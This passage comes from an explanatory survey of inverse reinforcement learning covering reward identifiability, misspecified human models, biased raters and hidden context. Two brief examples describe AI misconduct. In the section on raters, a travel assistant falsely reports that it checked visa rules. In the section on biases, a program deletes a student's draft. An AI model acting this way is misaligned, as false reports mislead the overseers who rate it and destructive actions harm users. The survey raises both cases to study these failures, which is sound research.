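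These are worst cases, and they include reward functions that nobody would propose, such as one that rewards a traveller with 20 points for being late. Limiting the form of the reward function excludes most such functions. A weighted sum of fare and travel time, for example, cannot include a bonus of 6 for arriving at M. A reward function with a separate number for every place can, so the flexibility that improves predictions in a familiar environment can make them less reliable elsewhere.

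### Learning from several environments

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count what is missing. In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, a reward function that depends on the state and the action consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. One number per state is therefore free. For maximum-entropy behaviour, they prove that this number is the state's long-run value. We can choose any values v(s), and exactly one reward function then produces both those values and the observed policy π:

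R(s, a) = (1/β) × log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v(s′) over next states)

Behaviour thus shows how attractive an action is overall, but not how much of the attraction is immediate and how much comes later.

A second environment can separate the two. On ordinary trips, the user's choices show that M's two legs together are worth 2 more than N's. During the strike she chooses N 98% of the time, which shows that N's first leg is worth 4 more than M's, so M's second leg must be worth 6 more than N's. Her choices during the strike rule out the shaped function, which predicted that she would choose N only 12% of the time.

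Cao and colleagues prove that two environments suffice to recover the whole reward function up to a constant, if the environments differ enough. With 100 states and 4 actions, the two policies give 400 equations for 200 unknown state values. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition for recovering the reward this way.

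The two environments can even be identical if the discount factors differ. Suppose an impatient traveller shares our user's rewards but counts the second leg at half its value. Going via M is worth 0 + 5 = 5 to her and going via N is worth 4 + 2 = 6, so she usually chooses N. Under the shaped function, going via M would be worth 6 + 2 = 8, so she would usually choose M.

A deadline can have a similar effect. On the last day, no later rewards remain, so a person's choices reflect only the immediate rewards and any final payoff. Cao and colleagues show that an observer can identify the reward function up to a constant from how her choices change as the deadline approaches. This requires that the rewards don't depend on the date, that any final payoff is known, and that her actions can take her through the states in enough different ways.

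All these results assume that the reward function stays the same while something else changes. That is plausible for one traveller before and during a strike, but much less so for two travellers who differ in patience and probably in other ways too. The environments also need to differ substantially. If they are nearly the same, so are the equations, and a small error in the estimated policy can cause a large error in the estimated reward.

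When an experimenter can design the environments, choosing them becomes part of the method. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that a small number of environments is enough if the experimenter can choose them freely. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider the more common situation in which only certain environments are available and demonstrations are hard to obtain. Their program first uses demonstrations from the expert in each environment to get a rough estimate. It then repeatedly selects the environment that would add the most information about what is still uncertain.

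In one test, a simulated expert walked through 100 mazes that had the same three goals but different walls. After 20 demonstrations, a version of the program that skipped the first phase did as well as a program that took the mazes in turn did after 100. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. When the expert couldn't reach any goal, it wandered at random, which showed that no ordinary square was worth more than any other.

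Choosing among the environments made no difference when they all revealed the same things. Villin and colleagues also prove that some error can remain if the program later acts in an environment that depends on parts of the reward that no earlier environment revealed. More demonstrations don't reduce that error. The mazes were a favourable test because the expert was a program that chose exactly as the behavioural model assumes, with a known β.

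A different kind of evidence can sometimes replace data from another environment. For instance, our assistant could ask the user whether she would rather be stranded at M or at N. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives a general way to work out how much ambiguity different sources of data leave, separately and together.

### Filling the gap with an assumption

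Economists often have data from only one environment and can't create another, so they usually assume that the reward of one action in each state is already known (Kang, 2026, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*). In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, that action is replacing the engine, because its price is known. The known rewards determine the long-run value of each state. Economists can then use the choice frequencies to compare every other action with the known one and recover the remaining rewards.

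Kang calls this a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it can accommodate any observed behaviour. But predictions for a new environment can depend on whether the assumed rewards are correct. Suppose both second legs and the first leg to N are assumed to be worth 0. The first leg to M must then be worth 2 to match the user's ordinary trips, so we would wrongly predict that she chooses M during the strike.

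Adversarial IRL is designed to learn the split between rewards and potentials instead of assuming it. It trains a neural network, with the shaping formula built in, to distinguish the expert's behaviour from an imitator's. Kang shows that it recovers the reward only when the reward depends on the state alone, the same action in the same state always has the same outcome, the states are suitably connected, and training reaches its exact optimum.

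### When the person's rationality is unknown

Everything so far assumes that we know how the person turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her *planner*, a rule that maps any reward function to a policy. The planner contains all her skill, habits and biases. A pair is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) is the policy she follows.

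Suppose a user keeps booking 30-minute connections at large airports and often misses her second flight. The natural explanation is that she wants to arrive and spend little, but underestimates how long it takes to walk between gates. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other explanations that work for any behaviour at all:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What an assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
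| To arrive cheaply | Well, except that she underestimates the walk | Suggest a longer connection |
| Nothing | By a fixed rule that ignores her goals | Anything, since she doesn't care |
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly | Book the 30-minute connection |
| To do anything except what she does | As badly as possible | Book any other flight |

In the third row, her reward function gives 1 to whatever action she takes and 0 to all others, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The fourth row reverses the reward function, and her planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. All four rows predict the same bookings.

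Their *no-free-lunch theorem* is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that returns that policy whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Watching the user at more airports doesn't help, because the theorem holds even if we know what she would do at every one of them.

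In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of a policy π under a reward function R is an average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

Without a prior P(p) over planners, there is no likelihood, so Bayes' rule cannot be applied. A behavioural model such as Boltzmann rationality supplies this prior by putting all the probability on one planner.

The same ambiguity arises when a system influences the people it learns from. If users buy a product after seeing manipulative advertisements, the system may conclude that they really like it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the purchases fit two explanations equally well. Either the users still choose rationally and want the product, or their goals have not changed and the advertisements have overridden their judgement.

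### How bad the worst case is

When a person's goals are unknown, a program might still search for a cautious policy that does fairly well whatever those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann point to a theorem that limits this approach. Whatever policy the program follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

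Let R be the reward function with the largest gap in value between its best and worst policies, and let D be that gap. If the value of the program's policy under R is at least D/2 below the best, its regret is at least D/2. Otherwise, its value is more than D/2 above the worst. Under −R, which reverses the sign of every reward, the worst policy becomes the best, so the program's regret is more than D/2.

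If the only options are a cheap flight and a fast one, and the user values one at 2 and the other at 0, the largest possible regret is 2. A program that chooses by coin toss has an average regret of 1 whichever flight the user prefers. Any other rule has a higher average regret for users who prefer one of the flights.

The bound applies only if we treat every reward function as a serious candidate, including the exact reverse of a sensible one. A program that gives such functions little probability should do much better, but the no-free-lunch theorem implies that it can't learn those probabilities from behaviour.

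### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference doesn't eliminate the three strange explanations, even though they look contrived.

They measure the complexity of an explanation by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of it. A simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit of length. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of the user's behaviour is a million bits long. Running the planner from any compatible pair on its reward function also reproduces her behaviour, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than a million bits. Each strange pair is the million-bit program with a few lines added. For the second row of the table, the added lines make the planner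 ignore the goal and output the behaviour directly. The strange explanations are therefore about as short as an explanation can be.

The natural explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe the user's biases in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation has to include many such details. It also has to settle what counts as a mistake. In studies of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. If all this adds 1,000 bits while a strange explanation adds 100, the strange one's prior probability is 2⁹⁰⁰ times higher. Because both predict the same behaviour,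 no amount of data changes that ratio.

This part of the argument is a conjecture, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might work by representing her goals and then planning imperfectly. In that case, the natural explanation could be only slightly more complex than that program. But it would still be only roughly as simple as the strange explanations, so an assistant would have no reason to prefer it.

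Reversing both parts of the natural explanation gives another pair, (−p, −R). In this explanation, the user wants to spend a lot and never arrive, but is so bad at getting what she wants that she usually arrives and spends little. It takes only a few more bits to describe than the natural explanation, because it adds only two minus signs. Preferring simpler explanations therefore barely helps to distinguish a set of goals from its opposite.

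Other definitions of simplicity run into similar problems. If we limit only the complexity of the goals, the favoured explanation is that the user wants nothing, and if we limit only that of the planner, it is that she always takes the highest immediate reward. Penalising explanations that take long to compute doesn't help, because the strange ones can be computed nearly as fast as the behaviour itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three strange pairs, but we could still explain half of her behaviour by a fixed rule and the other half by a desire to do exactly what she does.

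### How much depends on the programming language

A program's length depends on the language we write it in. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the natural explanation and every other explanation takes millions of characters. The simplicity argument fails in that language, as Armstrong and Mindermann themselves point out.

They therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations take only a short program. These include running a planner on a reward function, negating both, and turning a policy into the reward function that rewards following it. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition easily. But there is no accepted general definition of a reasonable language, and the theorem shows only that the strange explanations are at most some number of bits longer than the shortest one.

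If reversing both the goals and the planner changes the description length by only 10 bits, a simplicity prior favours one version by about 1,000 to 1. The theorem doesn't establish which version is favoured, so the answer could depend on an arbitrary feature of the language used to describe them.

A language could also favour the natural explanation for good reasons, because its designers had built in concepts such as "wants a low fare" and "misjudges distances". Its short programs would then be the explanations that people find sensible. But the designers would already have supplied a theory of what people want and where they go wrong.

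### What a modest assumption looks like

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring goals is hopeless. People judge each other's goals and mistakes every day, and often agree. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so people must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, because they concern what counts as acting well and which goals are likely. They hope a few simple ones would be enough, with the rest learned from data.

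The missed connections show how little it can take. Suppose the booking site sometimes displays the walking time between gates, and the user then reliably picks longer connections. We could add two assumptions:

1. When she can see the walking time, the connection she reliably picks is the one she prefers.
2. Displaying the walking time doesn't change how much she wants to catch her flight.

The first assumption rules out the user who wants nothing and the user who always acts against her own wishes. The second rules out the user who wants to do exactly what she does, since she would have to want longer connections only when the site displays the time. The remaining explanation is that the user wants to catch her flight and makes mistakes when she lacks information. Neither assumption specifies which flights she likes or dislikes, so this must still be inferred mostly from the data.

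A different kind of assumption limits how badly people choose. In Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues' *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), the designer assumes an upper limit on each person's regret. Suppose the values of a cheap flight and a fast flight add up to 1, and a user takes the cheap one 90% of the time. If her regret is at most 0.05, the cheap flight must be worth between 0.47 and 0.75. A second user with the same goal takes it 80% of the time, with a regret of at most 0.04. Combining the data from both users narrows the range to between 0.475 and 0.6.

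The feasible reward set can only shrink as the designer adds people. With enough variety among them, it can come close to the set that an optimal person's behaviour would give, even if nobody in the data is close to optimal. But it never excludes a reward function that values everything equally, so Kim and colleagues need further rules to pick a useful member. If a stated limit on regret is too strict, the set may exclude the true goal, and adding more people won't restore it. For example, if the cheap flight is really worth 0.9 and the fast one 0.1, the first user's regret is 0.08, which is over her limit.

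Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest looking at how a person decides, not only at what she does. They imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting so confidently that he may hold the one hand that beats it. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. These opposite goals lead to the same action. We could tell them apart if we could see whether she based her decision on the cards or on Bob's manner, but we would have to assume that we had correctly identified what each part of her thinking represents.

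Language models have learned from text in which people explain their own and each other's goals, so they can supply normative assumptions of this kind. The language model that rated the plausibility of goals in MindZero was in effect doing this. This does not solve the problem, because speech is also behaviour. When a user says that she meant to catch her flight, treating her words as a true report of her goal is itself an assumption, although usually a reasonable one.

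Some such assumption is unavoidable, so Russell's third principle, that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about preferences, is not enough by itself. Almost everyone would accept the same assumptions about missed connections, so it matters little that no data could confirm them. The choice is harder when a man says every January that he wants to stop smoking but buys cigarettes every week. We could trust his words and treat the purchases as lapses, or trust the purchases and conclude that he prefers to smoke and doesn't mean his resolutions. A record of everything he says and does would fit both accounts. A system that helps him has to choose between them or ask him which he endorses, and asking him again gives his words priority over his purchases.

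## What happens when the model of the person is wrong?

Every method of inferring goals relies on a model of how people behave, and no such model describes them exactly. Statisticians call this mismatch *misspecification*. It can lead a program to assign nearly all the probability to a goal that the person doesn't have. When the data are merely ambiguous, several goals fit, and a well-designed program spreads the probability among them.

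### Why more data doesn't help

Suppose a time-minded user is always in a rush when she books, so she takes whichever flight the website lists first. The cheap flight comes first on 70% of her routes. The travel assistant's model of her leaves out this habit and treats her as Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. In ten bookings, she takes seven cheap flights and three fast ones. The three fast bookings cancel out three of the cheap ones, but the other four move the assistant from equal priors to a 99.97% probability that she is price-minded.

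After 100 bookings, the odds in favour of the wrong goal are about e⁸⁰ to 1. If the assistant assumes the user is less reliable, it still becomes sure of the wrong goal, but more slowly. At β = 0.1, it needs 100 bookings to become as sure as it was after ten at β = 1.

Giving the assistant more goals to choose from doesn't help either. Suppose it allows the value of the cheap flight minus the value of the fast one to be any number. The true gap is −2. With a flat prior, the posterior narrows around a positive number instead:

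| Bookings | Estimated gap | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | −0.51 to 2.20 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.71 to 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 0.85 | 0.80 to 0.89 |

A Boltzmann-rational user would book the cheap flight 70% of the time if the gap were 0.85. In general, the posterior concentrates on the goal whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the person's true choice probabilities, even if that divergence is large. Here the divergence is 0.12 for the original price-minded goal and 0.92 for the time-minded one, so each booking adds an average of 0.8 to the log odds in favor of the price-minded goal. Similarly, fitting a Bradley–Terry model to raters who don't obey it gives the model's best fit to their choices, which is still wrong.

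A designer could catch this error by checking the assistant's predictions against the user's bookings. The user takes the cheap flight every time it is listed first and never when it is listed second, while the assistant predicts that the order makes no difference. If the designer adds listing order to the model, the assistant can infer that these bookings are no evidence about her goal, and its beliefs about that goal return to the prior. But if the website always lists the cheap flight first, a habit of picking the first flight and a preference for the cheap one produce identical records, so the designer would have to shuffle the list to tell them apart.

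### How much damage a small error does

Ignoring the flights altogether is a large departure from Boltzmann rationality. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that even a small error in the model of the person can lead to a large error in the inferred goal, but that under certain assumptions a nearly right model does lead to a nearly right goal. The paper measures the model's error by the KL divergence between the person's true choice probabilities and the assumed ones, and the goal's error by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters, such as the weights on price and time.

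Hong and colleagues prove a negative result for tasks in which actions vary continuously. For any dataset and any assumed model of the person, however small the allowed error in the model, there is a possible person for whom the squared error in the inferred goal is more than half the largest possible. Suppose a user can depart at any moment of the day, and the record contains one departure, at 09:14. She might want to leave late in the evening but have an odd attraction to the few milliseconds around 09:14. Because the interval is so short, the attraction hardly changes her overall probabilities. Yet it makes 09:14 more likely than any other single moment, so the program infers that she likes mornings.

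They consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to affect exactly the actions that were recorded. The invented user would also hardly ever leave within those few milliseconds, so the example depends on both an unusual user and a very unlikely record.

The positive result rests on two assumptions:

1. If the program used the correct behavioural model, exactly one set of reward parameters would fit the data best.
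2. The logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards as the reward parameters change, by at least some amount c. Roughly, if raising a parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again.

Hong and colleagues then prove that

average squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL error of the model

where the average on the right covers the situations the person actually meets.

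With unlimited data, the program picks the parameters that fit best. If the true parameters are at a distance x from these, they must fit worse by at least (c/2)x² because of the curvature. But they can't fit worse by more than the model's KL error, so (c/2)x² is at most that error.

Suppose the cheap flight always comes first, and a price-minded user leans towards the first flight as if it were worth 0.2 more. She books it 90% of the time instead of 88%, so the program infers a gap of 2.2 instead of 2. The model's KL error is 0.0019. If we know the gap lies between −3 and 3, then c is 0.045 and the bound on the error in the inferred gap is 0.29. If the gap could be anywhere between −6 and 6, the bound rises to 1.24, because choices between very unequal options hardly change as the gap grows.

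The second assumption can fail in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which moving up is the best first step when a certain reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Both assumptions fail for the user who always takes the first flight, because she would book the same flights whatever she wanted.

The bound can also be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues show that when a person discounts the future more heavily than the program assumes, the model's KL error is at most proportional to the difference between the two discount factors. One of their test settings has five actions, rewards of up to 3 and an assumed discount factor of 0.98. If the person's true factor is 0.97, the formula only guarantees that the KL error is below 500.

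Their experiments are more encouraging, because small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward in every case. In three grid worlds, simulated agents chose between a distant goal and a nearer but less valuable stopping point, and 30% of moves went astray. Some agents underestimated this risk, and others discounted the future too heavily. In Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, the program had to infer the pad's position from how the player flew.

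The team also collected Lunar Lander games from ten people and trained a network to imitate the players. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the team changed the assumed model step by step from a near-perfect player to the imitation network, the inferred position of the landing pad became steadily more accurate.

But each experiment had only one unknown number to infer, and each improved model was a mixture containing more of the correct answer than the last. When a person has several biases, correcting for one of them may not bring researchers closer to her goal, because that bias may have been cancelling out another.

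### Which errors a model can tolerate

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, partly because it measures error differently. Suppose one reward function assigns 0.01 to the cheap flight and 0 to the fast one, and another reverses these values. The squared distance between them is only 0.0002, but they rank the flights in opposite order. Skalse and Abate therefore use their distance, which ranges from 0 to 1 and depends only on how reward functions rank policies. It is 0 for identical rankings, 1 for opposite ones and about 0.5 for unrelated ones.

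A wrong model of the person can still be safe. If a program assumes Boltzmann rationality or maximum entropy, its inferred reward function is guaranteed to be within a distance ε of the true one if and only if each possible person behaves exactly as the model predicts for someone whose reward function is within ε of hers. In other words, the person's quirks must affect her behavior in the same way that a slightly different goal would in the model.

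The price-minded user who leans towards the first flight by 0.2 meets this condition, because she acts like an unbiased user with a gap of 2.2, who wants the same flight. A time-minded user might have a gap of −2 but lean towards the cheap flight by 3 because it comes first. She would then act like an unbiased user with a gap of 1, who wants the other flight.

The table applies this condition, along with results from Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, to a program that assumes Boltzmann rationality:

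| What the program gets wrong | What is still guaranteed in the same environment |
|---|---|
| The rationality parameter β | The ranking of all policies |
| The pattern of mistakes, if the best action is still the most likely one | The best policies, but not the ranking of the others |
| The discount factor, by any amount | Nothing useful: the distance can be about 0.5 |
| The transition probabilities, by any amount | Nothing useful: the distance can be about 0.5 |

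Skalse and Abate prove that a program assuming perfectly optimal behaviour can't guarantee even the best policies if its model of the person is wrong in any way.

The result about discount factors follows from potential shaping, which adds reward at one step and subtracts it at a later one. Suppose we change a traveller's reward function by adding 900 for arriving at airport M and subtracting 1,000 for the flight out of it. If her discount factor is 0.9, the changes cancel, because 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. If it is 0.91, going via M loses 10 in value, because 900 − 0.91 × 1,000 = −10, and this could easily reverse her choice of route. Scaling up both changes increases the loss, so no error in the discount factor is small enough to be safe.

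Transition probabilities have the same problem. Taking 200 off the reward for landing on time and adding 800 to the reward for landing late doesn't change the expected reward of a traveller who expects 80% of flights to be on time, but it adds 10 for one who expects 79%.

In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to a nearly correct ranking. They later proved that this cannot be guaranteed in general. That proof is also a worst-case result, and restricting the form of the reward function can exclude the extreme cases. Skalse and Abate point out that the designer must then be sure that the restricted form still includes the true reward function.

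Small errors in the observed choice frequencies can also reverse the inferred preference. A user who values the cheap flight 0.01 more than the alternative books it 50.25% of the time, and one who values it 0.01 less books it 49.75% of the time. If both options are worth almost the same to her, mistaking one user for the other does little harm. The mistake matters more if the program rescales her weak preference and weighs it against something else she wants.

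### The wrong set of options

A program can also be wrong about what a person was choosing from. Suppose the website hides flights that land after midnight, and the cheap flight lands at 1 a.m. A price-minded user never sees it and books the fast flight. If the program assumes that she saw both, then after three bookings it assigns a 99.8% probability to her being time-minded.

Leaving an option she had out of the model can be harmless. Suppose she also saw a compromise flight worth 1.5 to either kind of user. Omitting it raises the modeled probability of a cheap booking by the same factor under both goals, so the posterior doesn't change. The error matters when the two kinds of user value the omitted flight differently.

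Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied mistakes of this kind in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2020) and, according to Skalse and Abate, found that the effects can sometimes be catastrophic. In the example above, the program could avoid the error by recording what the website displayed instead of what the airline offered.

### Information missing from the record

People often know things that aren't in the data. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors choosing between two treatments. Treatment A is better for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is better for everyone else. The doctors always choose correctly, but the dataset leaves out blood pressure. Ordinary IRL would infer that B is the better treatment and that the doctors make a mistake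 a quarter of the time.

The same data fit both explanations. Benac and colleagues choose to trust the doctors, and ask how much information must be missing if their decisions were close to optimal. Their method has two stages:

1. Ordinary IRL finds the reward function that best explains all the decisions from the recorded information.
2. The program freezes that reward function and adds a separate correction for each patient, which makes certain treatments more or less rewarding in certain recorded conditions. It looks for the smallest corrections that make the decisions look nearly optimal.

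The average size of the corrections indicates how much relevant information is missing. The team first tested this on simulated journeys in which a hidden variable determined whether the traveller turned left or right. They then tested it on records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. Clinicians could give these patients intravenous fluid, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither.

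| Data | Actions matched by ordinary IRL | Actions matched with corrections | Average size of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journeys with one hidden choice | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Journeys with two independent hidden choices | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Intensive care, all recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.6 |
| Intensive care, time and weakly predictive variables | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.6 |
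| Intensive care, time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.7 |

For the journeys, the percentages count only the places where the hidden variable mattered. The corrections were about twice as large when there were two independent choices to explain. In the intensive-care data, adding weakly predictive variables hardly changed the size of the corrections, while adding all the recorded variables cut it by more than half. The measure therefore seems to reflect how relevant the missing information is, not just how many variables are missing.

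The better match to the clinicians' decisions is weaker evidence, because the method fits a correction to each patient to produce that match. It would explain away a doctor's real mistakes just as readily. Benac and colleagues accept that the method can't recover the missing facts, and recommend using it to flag datasets that may be unsafe for further analysis. A large correction would give a travel assistant a reason to ask the user what it doesn't know about her trips.

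### Raters with false beliefs

In RLHF, the person giving feedback is often the one who lacks information, because they may not know what the AI system did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by giving feedback on videos. Sometimes the raters gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they believed it had grasped the ball. The paper also cites later experiments in which language models led people with limited time or expertise to overrate the models' answers.

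They propose treating feedback as a judgment of what the rater believed had happened. They describe behaviour as a list of features and assign each feature the value the rater places on it. The behaviour's true value is the sum of these values over the features it actually has, while the rating is the sum over the features the rater thinks it has.

Suppose a travel assistant books a flight and reports that it also checked the visa rules, but it never checked them. The rater believes the report and gives it 5 points. She gives 3 points to another report that mentions only a booking. Standard training would treat a booking with a false claim as worth 5. A program that correctly accounts for what she believed can infer that a booking is worth 3 to her and a visa check is worth 2. What the assistant did in the first case is then worth only 3, or less if she also objects to false claims.

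This calculation works only if the rater's beliefs vary enough from report to report. If every report claimed a visa check, her ratings would show only that a booking and a check are worth 5 together. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the rater's beliefs about all the observations cover, in a precise linear sense, every combination of features that can occur.

The method also requires knowing the rater's features and beliefs, which the paper describes as unrealistic. The paper therefore proves that a program can use a different belief model, as long as it can represent everything the true one could and leaves no ambiguity of its own. It suggests building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but this proposal is preliminary and the paper does not test it. Where possible, it is simpler to show the rater a log of what the assistant did.

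### Modelling known biases

If researchers know how people depart from Boltzmann rationality, they can build the departure into the likelihood. A common example is *hyperbolic discounting*. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes people who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. With an ordinary discount factor, each day of delay reduces value by the same proportion, so the preference would never reverse. Under hyperbolic discounting, the value of a reward is its amount divided by 1 + k × delay. If k is 0.2 per day, the $100 in 30 days is worth $14.29 now and the $110 in 31 days is worth $15.28, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. Thirty days later, the same rewards are worth $100 and $91.67, so she takes the $100.

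In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman used an approximation of this rule to infer preferences. A program with such a model can explain both choices by a stable liking for money and a known distortion. Without it, the program has to treat one choice as a random mistake. The designer must also decide whether the person foresees her own change of mind. Shah and colleagues simulate both possibilities in a grid world. A naive planner, which doesn't foresee the change, heads for a large reward by a route that passes a small one, and gives in to temptation. A sophisticated planner, which does foresee it, takes a longer and more dangerous route to avoid the temptation.

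Other researchers have modelled people's false beliefs about how the world works. Hong and colleagues report that in 2018 Reddy, Dragan and Levine inferred rewards more accurately by also learning what people believed about the system they were controlling.

A program that assumes the wrong bias can do worse than one that assumes none. Shah and colleagues imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The natural explanation is that she underestimated the work. A program that assumes hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that she enjoys writing late into the night, and delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

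According to Hong and colleagues, *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) showed that a program that knows a person's type of irrationality can infer rewards better from that person than from an optimal one. Skalse and Abate add that the study found large errors when the model of the person was wrong, which shrank as the model improved.

A traveller who misjudges the odds can reveal more about what she wants than one who judges them correctly. Suppose she can take a coach, worth 1 to her, or wait for a standby seat on a flight, which she gets half the time. The flight is worth either 3 or 10 to her, and missing it is worth 0. If she judges the odds correctly and always takes the better option, she waits in both cases, because the expected value of waiting is 1.5 or 5, and both are more than 1. Her choice therefore doesn't reveal how much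 she values the flight. If she is a pessimist who thinks she has only a 20% chance of a seat, waiting seems worth 0.6 or 2 to her. She takes the coach if the flight is worth 3 and waits if it is worth 10, so her choice reveals which value is correct.

But if the program doesn't know she is a pessimist and she takes the coach, it will conclude that the flight is worth less than 2. The advantage also depends on which values the flight could have. If it could be worth either 1.5 or 3, the accurate traveller's choice would reveal which, while the pessimist would take the coach in both cases.

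### Learning the biases from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn them. They trained a neural network that takes in a map and a set of rewards and outputs the probability that the person will make each move. Once the network has learned how a person plans, the program can hold it fixed and adjust the rewards until the predicted moves match the observed ones.

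The impossibility theorems on unknown rationality show that goals and biases can't both be learned from behaviour without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and add one of two other assumptions. In one version, the program is given the person's rewards for some tasks and uses those tasks to learn how the person plans. In the other, they assume that the person behaves nearly optimally, so the program favours models of planning that do the same.

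Learning the planner could give better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this worsened the estimates far more than learning the biases improved them. Even when the program knew some of the rewards, an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better. Shah and colleagues conclude that, at least for the foreseeable future, systems need to combine learning with what researchers already know about human biases. They expected the method to improve as networks became better at planning, so the result is evidence about the tools of 2019 more than about the idea itself.

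### People who are still learning

Some errors in the behavioural model fade as data accumulate, because the person changes. A new subscriber to a film service may watch comedies, documentaries and thrillers before discovering that she likes thrillers best. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer about the preferences of someone like her from seeing what she chooses but not how much she enjoys it.

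They consider two kinds of learner. One is a *no-regret* learner, whose average regret per choice shrinks towards zero, by whatever method. The observer can then identify good actions by predicting that the learner will like whatever she chose last. The total regret of these predictions exceeds the learner's own by at most 1 (with rewards between 0 and 1). But the observer may never find out how the other options compare. If the learner watches only thrillers from the start, the observer can't tell whether she likes all genres equally or dislikes everything else, because both would count as no-regret learning.

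The other kind is Boltzmann-rational about her current estimates of what she likes, and these estimates approach the truth over time. Here the observer can recover the whole reward function, up to a constant, from how often she has chosen each option. Suppose she picks between thrillers and comedies at random for her first 20 films. After that, she watches thrillers 80% of the time, which at β = 1 corresponds to a true gap of 1.39. On average, the estimates develop as follows:

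| Films watched | Share of thrillers | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 0 |
| 40 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 200 | 77% | 1.21 |
| 2,000 | 79.7% | 1.37 |

The early films bias the estimate, but their influence fades as she watches more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this and extend it to tasks with many states. If the learner's total error grows in proportion to the square root of the number of choices, the observer's average error shrinks towards zero almost as fast as hers. The bound is weak for options she rarely picks, since the observer has little evidence about them.

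The work is purely theoretical and assumes that the observer knows β and that the person eventually learns her own preferences correctly. If she keeps choosing thrillers only because the service puts them at the top of the page, the observer's estimate will converge to the wrong preferences, as it did for the user who always took the first flight.

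## What is learned when the data come from people who disagree?

A program can model every individual correctly and still make mistakes by treating many individuals as one. Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons from many raters, without recording in the training data who made each choice or why. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's judgement but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, her mood, the day of the week, or the instructions she was following.

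In one hypothetical example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college, using feedback from its customers. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students lose information they need to pay for college.

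### The Borda count

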